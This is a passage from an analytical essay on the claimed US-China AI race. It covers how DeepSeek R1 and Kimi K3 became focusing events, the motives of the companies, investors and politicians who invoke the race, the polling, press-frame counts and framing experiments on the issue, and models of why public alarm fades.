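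K3 also threatened Anthropic and OpenAI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) reported that many businesses were already choosing Chinese models over the two companies' stronger but more expensive ones. Within a week of the launch, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training, and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If Kratsios was right, Moonshot had got around American controls, and K3 was weaker evidence of what China could do by itself. That would be a reason to enforce the chip rules, but not much of a reason to drop safety rules.

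Others drew different conclusions from K3. Constantin reports that within about a day of the launch, Sacks had warned about American regulation, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had blamed immigration policy, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus had asked why American companies were spending a trillion dollars to stay so narrowly ahead. Marcus wanted Congress to investigate. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) opposed a ban on Chinese models, partly because people elsewhere could still use them.

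Birkland's theory allows for this. He found that an event changes policy mainly when an organized group is ready to use it. Scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake preparation, for example, while few people did the same for hurricanes. Many people were already promoting the race claim before R1 caused any panic. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post on January 21, 2025, six days before the market crash. It told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan, according to Transformer.

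Focusing-event theory explains past events better than it predicts new ones. An oil spill does visible damage, but someone has to explain why a good, free AI model from Beijing is bad for Americans. So whether a model release counts as a focusing event depends partly on who is available to interpret it.

### Proposals to regulate

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The scandal had nothing to do with China, but Zuckerberg warned senators of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer treats this as an early example of a technology company using China to ward off regulation, and notes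 that two years earlier Zuckerberg had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in September 2026. On the 12th, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with his concerns. The next day Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He also ruled out a moratorium, though Amodei had not proposed one.

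By Tuesday, Johnson was saying that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the companies should answer for what they built but that it was important to stay ahead of China, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Revell (2026) reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that Bessent also told Congress the way to push back against China was to develop more open-source AI in America.

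Amodei's essay gave reporters a reason to ask the administration about the AI race with China, but the administration already had its answer. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). His most dramatic line, that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, came on September 8, four days before the essay. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) adds that Trump had aimed similar warnings mostly at people who wanted to limit data centers or slow AI down, at a time when state lawmakers were proposing data center restrictions at a record pace.

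People at least learn something about China when a Chinese model sets off the alarm, but not when a proposal to regulate does. Trump and Johnson offered no new evidence of Chinese progress in this exchange, though that doesn't prove bad faith. If a rule would help a rival, it's natural to say so when someone proposes it.

Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman that they should "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But if every lost month helps China, a voluntary slowdown at the leading American companies should worry him as much as a compulsory one. He may have been calling their bluff, but if not, he was objecting to government rules rather than to lost time.

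### Who makes the claim, and what they want

OpenAI is the best-documented case of a company using the race with China to argue for policies it wants. In March 2025 it sent the Trump administration its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer's analysis, the document mentions China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

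The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because Trump had ordered the plan in the name of American AI "dominance" and anyone hoping to influence it would have talked about rivals. The range of the requests is better evidence. Competition with China bears fairly directly on how fast the United States builds data centers, but much less on whether OpenAI should pay for the books and articles it trains on, which authors and newspapers were suing the company over at the time.

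Other AI companies have used the claim for other purposes. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Meta put more than $85 million into the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. Nvidia, which loses sales because of export controls, calls them "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

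Defense contractors want the Pentagon to buy more AI. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Transformer reports that the Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In roughly the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The military might have bought much of this anyway, but both companies had an obvious reason to keep warning about China.

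Investors gain less directly. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's firm, joined OpenAI's Greg Brockman in launching a political fund called Leading the Future. It raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Soon after publishing his 2024 warning about the race, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. Transformer puts the hedge fund's size at over $1.5 billion.

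Think tanks publish reports and proposals built on the claim of an AI race with China, sometimes with money from people who have a stake in the result. In 2017 the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the Pentagon, published a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the AI contest to the space race. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, funds another think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and founded a company in 2023 to build AI attack drones.

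Funders worried about catastrophic risks do not fit this commercial pattern. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave money to RAND and to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose alumni did key work on the October 2022 chip controls. The foundation wanted to reduce the danger from advanced AI, and some people in its circle thought that required keeping China from developing it first. Transformer, which criticizes this network, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The foundation has close links with Anthropic, so it isn't entirely separate from the companies.

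The claim is useful to politicians in both parties. Schumer used it to call for more bipartisan work on AI, while Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, said his party would support no meaningful AI regulation because it wanted to preserve American dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, called the method an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

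People who have watched lobbyists invoke China agree that it works. According to Responsible Statecraft, Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor AI regulation switch to saying "we need to beat the Chinese" when he brings up China. In the same article, the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that experienced lobbyists would not keep talking about China if it achieved nothing. But Andreessen has reason to exaggerate his own influence, and Hashim edits Transformer, so the critical articles in Responsible Statecraft and Transformer are not really independent. Neither article shows that a lawmaker changed a vote.

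### Whether they believe it

Many of the people who say America must beat China would profit if others believed them, but there is also decent evidence that some of them are sincere.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects what researchers and company leaders have written about advanced AI and finds a coherent set of beliefs, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents believe that self-improving AI could make a short lead permanent, and that the leader could then develop weapons and cyberattacks that disable its rivals' defenses, including their nuclear forces, with little loss to itself. Someone who believed this would call for winning the race even with no money at stake. Aschenbrenner argues for the doctrine at length, and Amodei has made parts of the case in several essays.

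Statements to investors are poorer evidence of sincerity. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Anthropic's leaders may have believed this, but a company raising money would want investors to believe it either way.

A better test of sincerity is whether people stick to a claim when doing so hurts their interests. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei said it would be dangerous for China to lead, but also offered to slow his own company down. Altman said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. In a July letter, 1,134 people who worked at AI labs had urged the government to create ways of controlling how fast AI advances, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. These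 actions are hard to explain if the companies mention China only to avoid rules.

Some earlier warnings look more self-interested. In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Zuckerberg's shift from courting China to warning about it was at least convenient, although he could have sincerely changed his mind after failing to get Facebook into the country.

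By September 2026 almost everyone in the debate was accusing someone else of hidden motives. Sacks said that AI companies wanted to slow down because they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, called the executives' apocalyptic warnings a "misdirection play" and the argument about China a canard. Chinese commentators quoted by Qi in the state-run Global Times said that the companies and the administration both really wanted to contain China. Critics had earlier accused AI companies of talking up the race to move faster, and now others accused the same companies of talking up danger for selfish reasons. An accusation made against almost every position doesn't help much in deciding which one is right.

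A claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from it. Anthropic would gain from a government crackdown on distillation, but traffic records could help settle whether Moonshot distilled Anthropic's model. A speaker's interest is a reason to discount their unsupported word and look for other evidence. Considering who benefits is most useful when judging whether the race claim justifies a particular policy. There is good evidence that Chinese companies compete hard with American ones, but the policies said to follow from this often match the business plans of the companies proposing them.

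### How the claim produces its own evidence

Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder argue that people use claims about an AI race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then point to these as proof that a race is under way, which justifies more of them. This explanation does not depend on anyone's motives. Liu and Widder call the process "discursive-material articulation", meaning that talk and physical things such as chips and data centers keep reshaping each other.

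Their clearest example is the chip that DeepSeek used. The United States restricted chip exports, so Nvidia designed the H800, a weaker processor that it could legally sell in China. DeepSeek trained a very good model on H800s. In a report, a House committee then treated the result as evidence of leakage, accused Nvidia of skirting the controls, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Export controls meant to win the race had helped produce an event that officials cited as a reason for more controls.

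Investors and governments funded data centers because they believed that better AI required ever more computing power, and the data centers then seemed to confirm that belief. DeepSeek's R1 model should have weakened it, because R1 got strong results with a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed American rivals needed. But neither the American nor the Chinese government gave up the belief, and American officials responded to R1 by calling for more energy and faster construction.

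To see how far official talk matched what other people were saying, Liu and Widder compared US government texts and Chinese state media with discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, in the months after R1's release. The four groups saw very different things in the same Nvidia chip:

| | Official texts | Online discussion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that was leaking | Nvidia's share price |
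| China | A blockade that had failed | Continued dependence on Nvidia's software |

The Chinese news agency Xinhua wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that export controls could hold back Chinese AI. Engineers on Zhihu also cheered DeepSeek, but pointed out that it still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. The online discussions were less triumphant than Xinhua's coverage and less preoccupied with national defeat than Congress was.

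Liu and Widder conclude that commentary on the race does more than describe an existing fact, and that technology enthusiasts in both countries know this. The second claim goes further than their comparison of Reddit and Zhihu users supports. Those users are not a cross-section of either country, and someone who talks about Nvidia's share price may still believe in the race. The feedback loop also doesn't rule out a real rivalry, since two countries that really are competing will also arm against each other and cite each other's preparations.

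The loop does reveal a problem with how people use evidence. If they take a strong Chinese model as proof that export controls need tightening and a weak one as proof that the controls are working, no model could count as evidence against the controls. Supporters of controls can avoid this by saying in advance what would change their minds, such as Chinese companies matching American ones using only Chinese chips. Supporters of deregulation face the same problem. Sacks could cite a strong Chinese model as proof that rules were holding America back and a weak one as proof that deregulation was working.

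American claims also affect people in China. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the White House released the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told her group that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that other companies would develop their models anyway, so he had no choice but to "join the cruel arms race". Zhang (2026), who translated the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, also quotes him as saying that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which is what Amodei fears China will do.

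Some people in China have encouraged American alarm. After R1 came out, accounts linked to the Chinese state promoted the claim that it threatened American dominance in AI, according to Graphika, a company that tracks online influence campaigns. They wanted to celebrate a Chinese success, but their message was almost the same as what American lobbyists were telling Congress.

The loop can be interrupted, at least briefly. Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. Eight days later, on September 16, he said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI with China at talks that weekend (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

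## What press counts, hearings and polls show

R1 and Kimi K3 caused loud alarm in Washington, but we need other evidence to judge how common race talk is and whether the public shares the alarm. Researchers have counted race talk in the press, hearing titles give a rough idea of how common it is in Congress, and pollsters have asked Americans about the race in several ways. Many Americans say they want the United States to lead in AI, but very few rank AI among the country's most important issues.

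### Race talk in the press

In an early count published in 2020, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for what they called the competition frame. A *frame* is a way of presenting a subject that emphasizes some features over others. The competition frame presents AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether companies or countries. The number of articles using it grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

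CSET also found that most articles used the frame to explain the state of the world, though a growing share used it to argue for a change or criticized the frame itself. The Americans most often associated with arguing for a change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

Three outlets is a narrow base, and two of them write for foreign-policy specialists. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, therefore searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources had published from 2012 to 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and looked in these for four frames:

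| Frame | What it predicts or describes | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3 percent |
| Economic gold rush | AI creates enormous wealth | 670 | 337 | 0.6 percent |
| World without work | AI replaces human labor | 688 | 301 | 0.5 percent |
| Killer robots | Weapons choose and attack targets by themselves | 480 | 96 | 0.2 percent |

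Competition was the most common of the four frames, but just over 1 percent of AI articles in 2020 used it. Many of the rest were financial reports or product news with no view about where AI was heading. As in the first study, the competition frame's share peaked in 2015. It then fell and leveled out through 2020.

The number of articles using a frame can rise while the frame's share of AI coverage falls, because the share also depends on how much journalists write about AI. If race articles double while AI articles triple, the share falls by a third. The 2020 figures imply about 56,000 AI articles in that year, close to half of the nine-year total. Growth was even faster after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that AI coverage on 18 popular news sites rose tenfold in six months. Race talk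 could have increased fivefold over that period and still lost half its share. The share is therefore a good measure of how the race claim does against other ideas about AI, but not of how often people come across it.

The CSET counts depend on keywords. The search matched mentions of AI within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" and "rivalry". A sentence like "if we tie down our AI companies, Beijing will get there first" makes the race argument without using any of these terms. The search also picked up a lot of ordinary business rivalry, and competition articles mentioned Google more than any other organization. More than a fifth of the competition uses came from PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases. The database did not include The Wall Street Journal or The Washington Post, and some outlets appeared in it only in 2020, which would inflate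 that year's numbers.

Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 articles for ones the search had missed and found six that should have counted, or 2.4 percent. At that rate, the search would have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 AI articles in which it found no frame, almost as many as the 3,207 it found. Because this estimate rests on only six cases, the true number could be from about 1,100 to 6,300. I would therefore trust the trend more than the level, since the trend is reliable as long as the search missed a similar proportion each year.

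In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to extract the moral of 8,924 AI stories published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Morals about skepticism, risk and greed were more common in North American stories than elsewhere, and morals about competitiveness and progress were less common. Much of this difference reflects how gloomy North American news is in general. The gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0 once the researchers adjusted for how negative the articles were.

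Competitiveness is a rough stand-in for the race claim, since a journalist can praise a competitive company without mentioning China. The sample also ends four months before DeepSeek released R1, so neither this study nor CSET's can show how much the press wrote about a race in 2025 and 2026.

### Hearings in Congress

In 2023 and 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings under the heading "Oversight of AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings*, a study of the 15 hours of testimony, lists their topics: rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Neither China nor a race is on the list. Abiri notes that Ted Cruz called his May 2025 Senate hearing "Winning the AI Race".

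*Hearings*, a partial online list of committee meetings, has 40 entries from March 2025 to May 2026. Some are listed only because the subcommittee involved has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, including one on the stone slab industry and another on court packing. About 25 have titles that are clearly about AI. Five of those mention China, Chinese companies or a race, and four of them took place between December 2025 and April 2026. Six others share the title "Building an AI-Ready America" and deal mostly with workers and schools. The rest cover subjects such as electricity, chatbots, health care and copyright.

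So the race was a regular theme in Congress, but most AI hearings were billed as being about other topics. The change since 2023 is harder to judge because the earlier series came from one subcommittee, while the list covers many. The list also has gaps. It leaves out "Why American AI Must Lead", a hearing of the House committee on China that Representative André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, later mentioned in an opening statement.

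Hearing titles also don't show what people say in the hearings. Brett Guthrie declared an AI arms race at a session on mineral refineries, and Blake Moore complained at a Ways and Means subcommittee hearing that such talk had become "commonplace," according to Roll Call. Moore's complaint is one congressman's impression, not a count, but he is a Republican who wasn't disputing the goal of winning the race.

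### How much the public cares

The RAND American Life Panel surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025, a few months after R1. It asked them to rate the importance of US world leadership in AI from 0, "unimportant", to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest". RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical, with 38 percent choosing 10.

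RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans see AI as a contest the country must win. But respondents didn't have to choose between goals, so someone who rated AI leadership 10 might have rated a dozen other goals 10 as well. Respondents who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that this worry comes from broader views of China rather than from fears about AI.

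Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports less dramatic numbers. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too or not at all important. Pew's questions and scales differ from RAND's, so the results don't show that concern has fallen since RAND's survey. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent thought leading was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

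Pew also asked which country was ahead. Thirty-six percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said they were about equal and 33 percent weren't sure. The belief that China is strong in AI predates DeepSeek. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 survey in which 52 percent rated China's AI research as above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent for American research. If people already thought China was ahead, the news that it was catching up may have surprised them less than it surprised officials in Washington.

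Voters who care about AI may also rank other issues higher. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2 percent of voters named AI as the most important issue facing the country, and 4 percent put it first or second. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found in the same month that likely voters' top issues were threats to democracy, the economy, immigration and health care, which together accounted for 84 percent of answers. Puck's figures cover AI as a whole, so the share who would put the race with China first must be smaller. Both polls came before the industry leaders' September calls for a slowdown, and AI may have moved up since.

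Even among people's priorities for AI, competing with China ranks fairly low. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on a September poll of 2,140 adults. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that the country should be able to do better than "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

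Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that AI would probably affect the midterm elections mainly through energy prices, which voters partly blame on data centers. He thought the claim of an AI race with China might rally Republicans and make data centers more acceptable. But he said voters mostly hadn't accepted a similar argument about paying more for energy because of the war in Iran.

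### The difference between the parties

Republicans care more about leading, and Democrats worry more about the speed of AI. The first row below comes from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which reports on the same September poll. The last three come from a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, also from September, described in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Politico compared people by their 2024 vote rather than by party.

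| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 76 percent | 54 percent |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 34 percent | 54 percent |
| China is ahead of the United States in AI (Pew Research Center) | 43 percent | 30 percent |
| There is at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (Landymore) | 70 percent | 60 percent |
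| AI development should pause (Landymore) | 58 percent | 44 percent |
| Companies should keep building powerful AI for its benefits (Landymore) | 28 percent | 40 percent |

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think that China is ahead in AI, but less likely to think that leading matters. So believing that the United States is behind is not enough to alarm people about an AI race; they also have to care who is ahead.

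Republicans and Democrats are closer on how dangerous AI is. A majority of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of catastrophe, and slightly more of them wanted to pause AI development than to continue it. Party may matter even less to people's views on regulation in general. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries including the United States and China, found that political ideology did not predict whether people agreed that AI requires regulation. But that result pools all seven countries, so there could still be a division within the United States.

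### Safety or the lead

Polls that make people choose between AI safety and a lead over China are more informative about the race argument, but their results depend on exactly what people have to give up.

In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully to manage risks or advanced rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose care and two in ten chose speed, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). But a voter could choose care without accepting that China would win. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found even more support, 86 percent to 9, for making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", though that question did not mention China.

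In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might let China take the lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority still preferred the stricter rules, and that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it even with that risk. The company had found much the same in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress, but most chose the rules when they had to pick.

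The Politico poll showed less support for caution. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that people were split on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind was acceptable to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

The results may differ because Change Research asked about rules while Politico asked about slowing down. Voters may think that stricter rules would shrink the lead less than a deliberate slowdown would, as estimates by Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland also suggest. This is only a guess, because the polls also differed in date and sample.

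Some of the polling comes from groups with a stake in the answer. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' organizations, commissioned a survey in which AI guardrails and copyright protection, two issues it campaigns on, were more popular than American leadership over China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). But its result agrees with the Fox News and Change Research polls, and with a 2024 poll in which, according to TIME, a large majority of voters were skeptical of racing China without regulation.

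### Experiments on race framing

A poll can show what people think after hearing about China. Finding out whether hearing about it changed their minds takes an experiment in which researchers randomly give people different messages.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment as part of the 2018 survey and published it in 2019. All participants first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three versions of a short news article. The first quoted a senior security official saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning about war but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said whether they agreed that the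 United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to GovAI. The article urging Americans to stay ahead of China did little to change preferences.

This is weak evidence that race talk is ineffective, because the comparison group had also just read that an arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe therefore tested only what a further message added to that claim. They also found that Americans didn't see the two policies as opposites. Respondents weakly supported both, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

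The experiment didn't measure support for regulation, so it can't show whether race framing reduces it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* includes a newer experiment on regulation, a *conjoint* study in which people judge hypothetical policies whose features vary at random. It can show which kinds of rules people prefer, but not whether a warning about China would turn them against a rule. The Change Research surveys don't show this either, because they had no comparison group that considered the same rules without the mention of China.

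A direct test would be fairly simple. Pollsters could ask 2,000 people whether they support a particular safety law, after telling a random half of them that the law might help China take the lead. This would give them a good chance of detecting a difference in support of about six percentage points between the two groups.

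## Why race alarm fades

American alarm about losing to China in AI surged after R1 in January 2025 and again after Kimi K3 in July 2026, easing somewhat in between. Researchers have been trying since the 1970s to explain why public concern about a problem drops, often before anyone has solved it. Two of their models help explain why alarm about the AI race fades, although both were designed mainly for domestic problems.

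### Two models of public attention

The economist Anthony Downs proposed the *issue-attention cycle* in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about Americans' sudden interest in the environment. He thought that many domestic problems go through five stages:

1. *Pre-problem.* A bad condition exists and worries some experts, but most of the public hasn't noticed it.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Dramatic events alert the public, and people feel confident that the country can solve the problem soon.
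3. *Realizing the cost of significant progress.* People learn that a solution would be expensive and would require large groups to give something up.
4. *Gradual decline of intense public interest.* Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering stage two.
5. *Post-problem.* The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programs that the government created for it mostly survive.

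Parts of this fit the AI race. Specialists were following DeepSeek before R1 alarmed a wider audience, and arguments about data centers and their electricity use followed the confident talk of winning.

Other parts of the cycle fit badly. Downs thought it applied to problems that hurt a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, and that come from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few. Smog, for example, comes from cars that millions of people want to keep driving. A Chinese lead in AI would hurt no particular minority, and the feared harm lies mostly in the future. Downs also expected interest to drop once a problem stopped being exciting to watch. Poverty produces few sudden events, but Chinese companies release new models every few months.

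The issue-attention cycle also extends beyond domestic policy. Peters and Hogwood (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985) counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. The changes came in bursts in almost every field, including defense, where 61 percent of the defense changes fell in the 1940s. But a world war drove that burst, so it is weak evidence of how long people stay worried about a rival in peacetime.

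Later researchers criticized Downs for not explaining what drives the cycle and for ignoring competition between issues, as Nisbet and Huge (2006) recount in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk built their own model around this competition in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). They treat public attention as a scarce resource. Each *public arena*, such as a newspaper or a congressional committee, has a *carrying capacity*, the number of problems it can handle at once. A front page has room for a few stories, and people have limited time, money and sympathy for troubles outside their own lives. Problems therefore compete with each other, and so do different ways of describing the same problem. Drama and novelty help a problem win. If people hear about it in the same terms too often, it loses its drama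 and a fresher problem takes its place, whether or not conditions have improved.

Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, turned part of this model into equations. If an issue has a share *a* of all attention now and had a share *b* one step earlier, its next share is roughly

*a* + α(*a* − *b*) + ε,

where α measures how strongly the media and their audiences favor whatever is trending, and ε is random noise. The model then replaces negative shares with zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 100 percent. Suppose that α is 1.5 and there is no noise. An issue that has just risen from 10 to 14 percent would go to 20 percent next, while one that has slipped from 40 to 38 percent would drop to 35. Momentum works in both directions, and no issue can grow for long because total attention is fixed.

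Castaldo and colleagues call this a toy model and deliberately leave out external shocks such as wars and earthquakes. That is a big omission for race alarm, because a strong Chinese AI model is such a shock. The idea that issues compete for attention also needs adjusting for a foreign rival, because politicians can connect China to almost any other subject, from coal to copyright. Attention to the race may therefore rise along with attention to those subjects instead of competing with them.

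Between them, the two models and the events of 2025 and 2026 suggest six reasons why the alarm might fade.

### Competition from other issues

If jobs, electricity prices and AI accidents draw attention away from the race with China, attention to the race should fall when those issues become prominent and recover when they fade.

Research on attention to wars suggests that whether a new issue draws attention away from an older one may depend on how closely the two are related. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, analyzed 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky from before and after the Iran war began on February 28, 2026. Nearly half of the users whose conflict-related reposts had mostly been about Russia and Ukraine shifted their focus to Iran. But attention to Israel and the Palestinians rose along with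 attention to Iran. By the summer, users had partly returned to their earlier interests.

Jobs, electricity and accidents are closely related to the AI race, so they could easily draw attention to it, as happened with data centers. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a federal moratorium on building them. Supporters of data centers responded by talking about China. *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, even alleged that Beijing seemed to be running a campaign against American data centers through Sanders. Its main evidence was that Sanders had invited two Chinese academics to speak at an event on AI risk, which is far too little to support the charge. But the article shows how a local dispute about land and electricity can become one about China.

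AI accidents had a similar effect. When someone tried to hack Hugging Face in July, the company found that the safety limits on commercial AI tools hindered its defense, so it used a Chinese model instead. Duncan reports in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that people worried about the American lead saw this as a warning. In September, accidents involving AI agents helped persuade company leaders to ask for a slowdown, and the administration responded by talking about the race.

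The evidence about voters is somewhat better than the evidence about Washington. In 2026 polls, respondents ranked AI low among national issues, and more people wanted the government to protect workers from AI than to compete with China. *The Big Picture*, a review of China policy by the consultancy The Asia Group, predicted that China would be only a "tertiary" influence on opinion in the midterm elections, and that candidates would mention it most when it affected local concerns such as farm exports, factories and the price of goods.

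Congress spent most of its legislative time in 2025 confirming nominees, passing a budget bill, raising the debt ceiling, and funding and reopening the government. Yet it held 56 hearings related to China, 47 percent more than in 2024, including six devoted entirely to AI. Most of the 56 took place in the first half of the year. The later drop could mean that the shock of DeepSeek's R1 was wearing off, but the government also shut down for 43 days in the autumn. Other business probably limited legislation on China more than it limited discussion of China.

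### Repetition

If repetition weakens race alarm, each new event should cause a smaller reaction than a similar earlier one. *A topic among others*, a study of how Finnish journalists covered the COVID-19 pandemic, describes this as issue fatigue. Reporters run out of new angles and sources, find it harder to interest their editors, and gradually lose their audience.

Representative Blake Moore's complaint about race talk in January 2026 suggests some fatigue in Congress, but Kimi K3 still caused a new burst of alarm six months later. That reaction was certainly not small, though it may have been smaller than the reaction to R1. Nobody has compared the two with the same measure.

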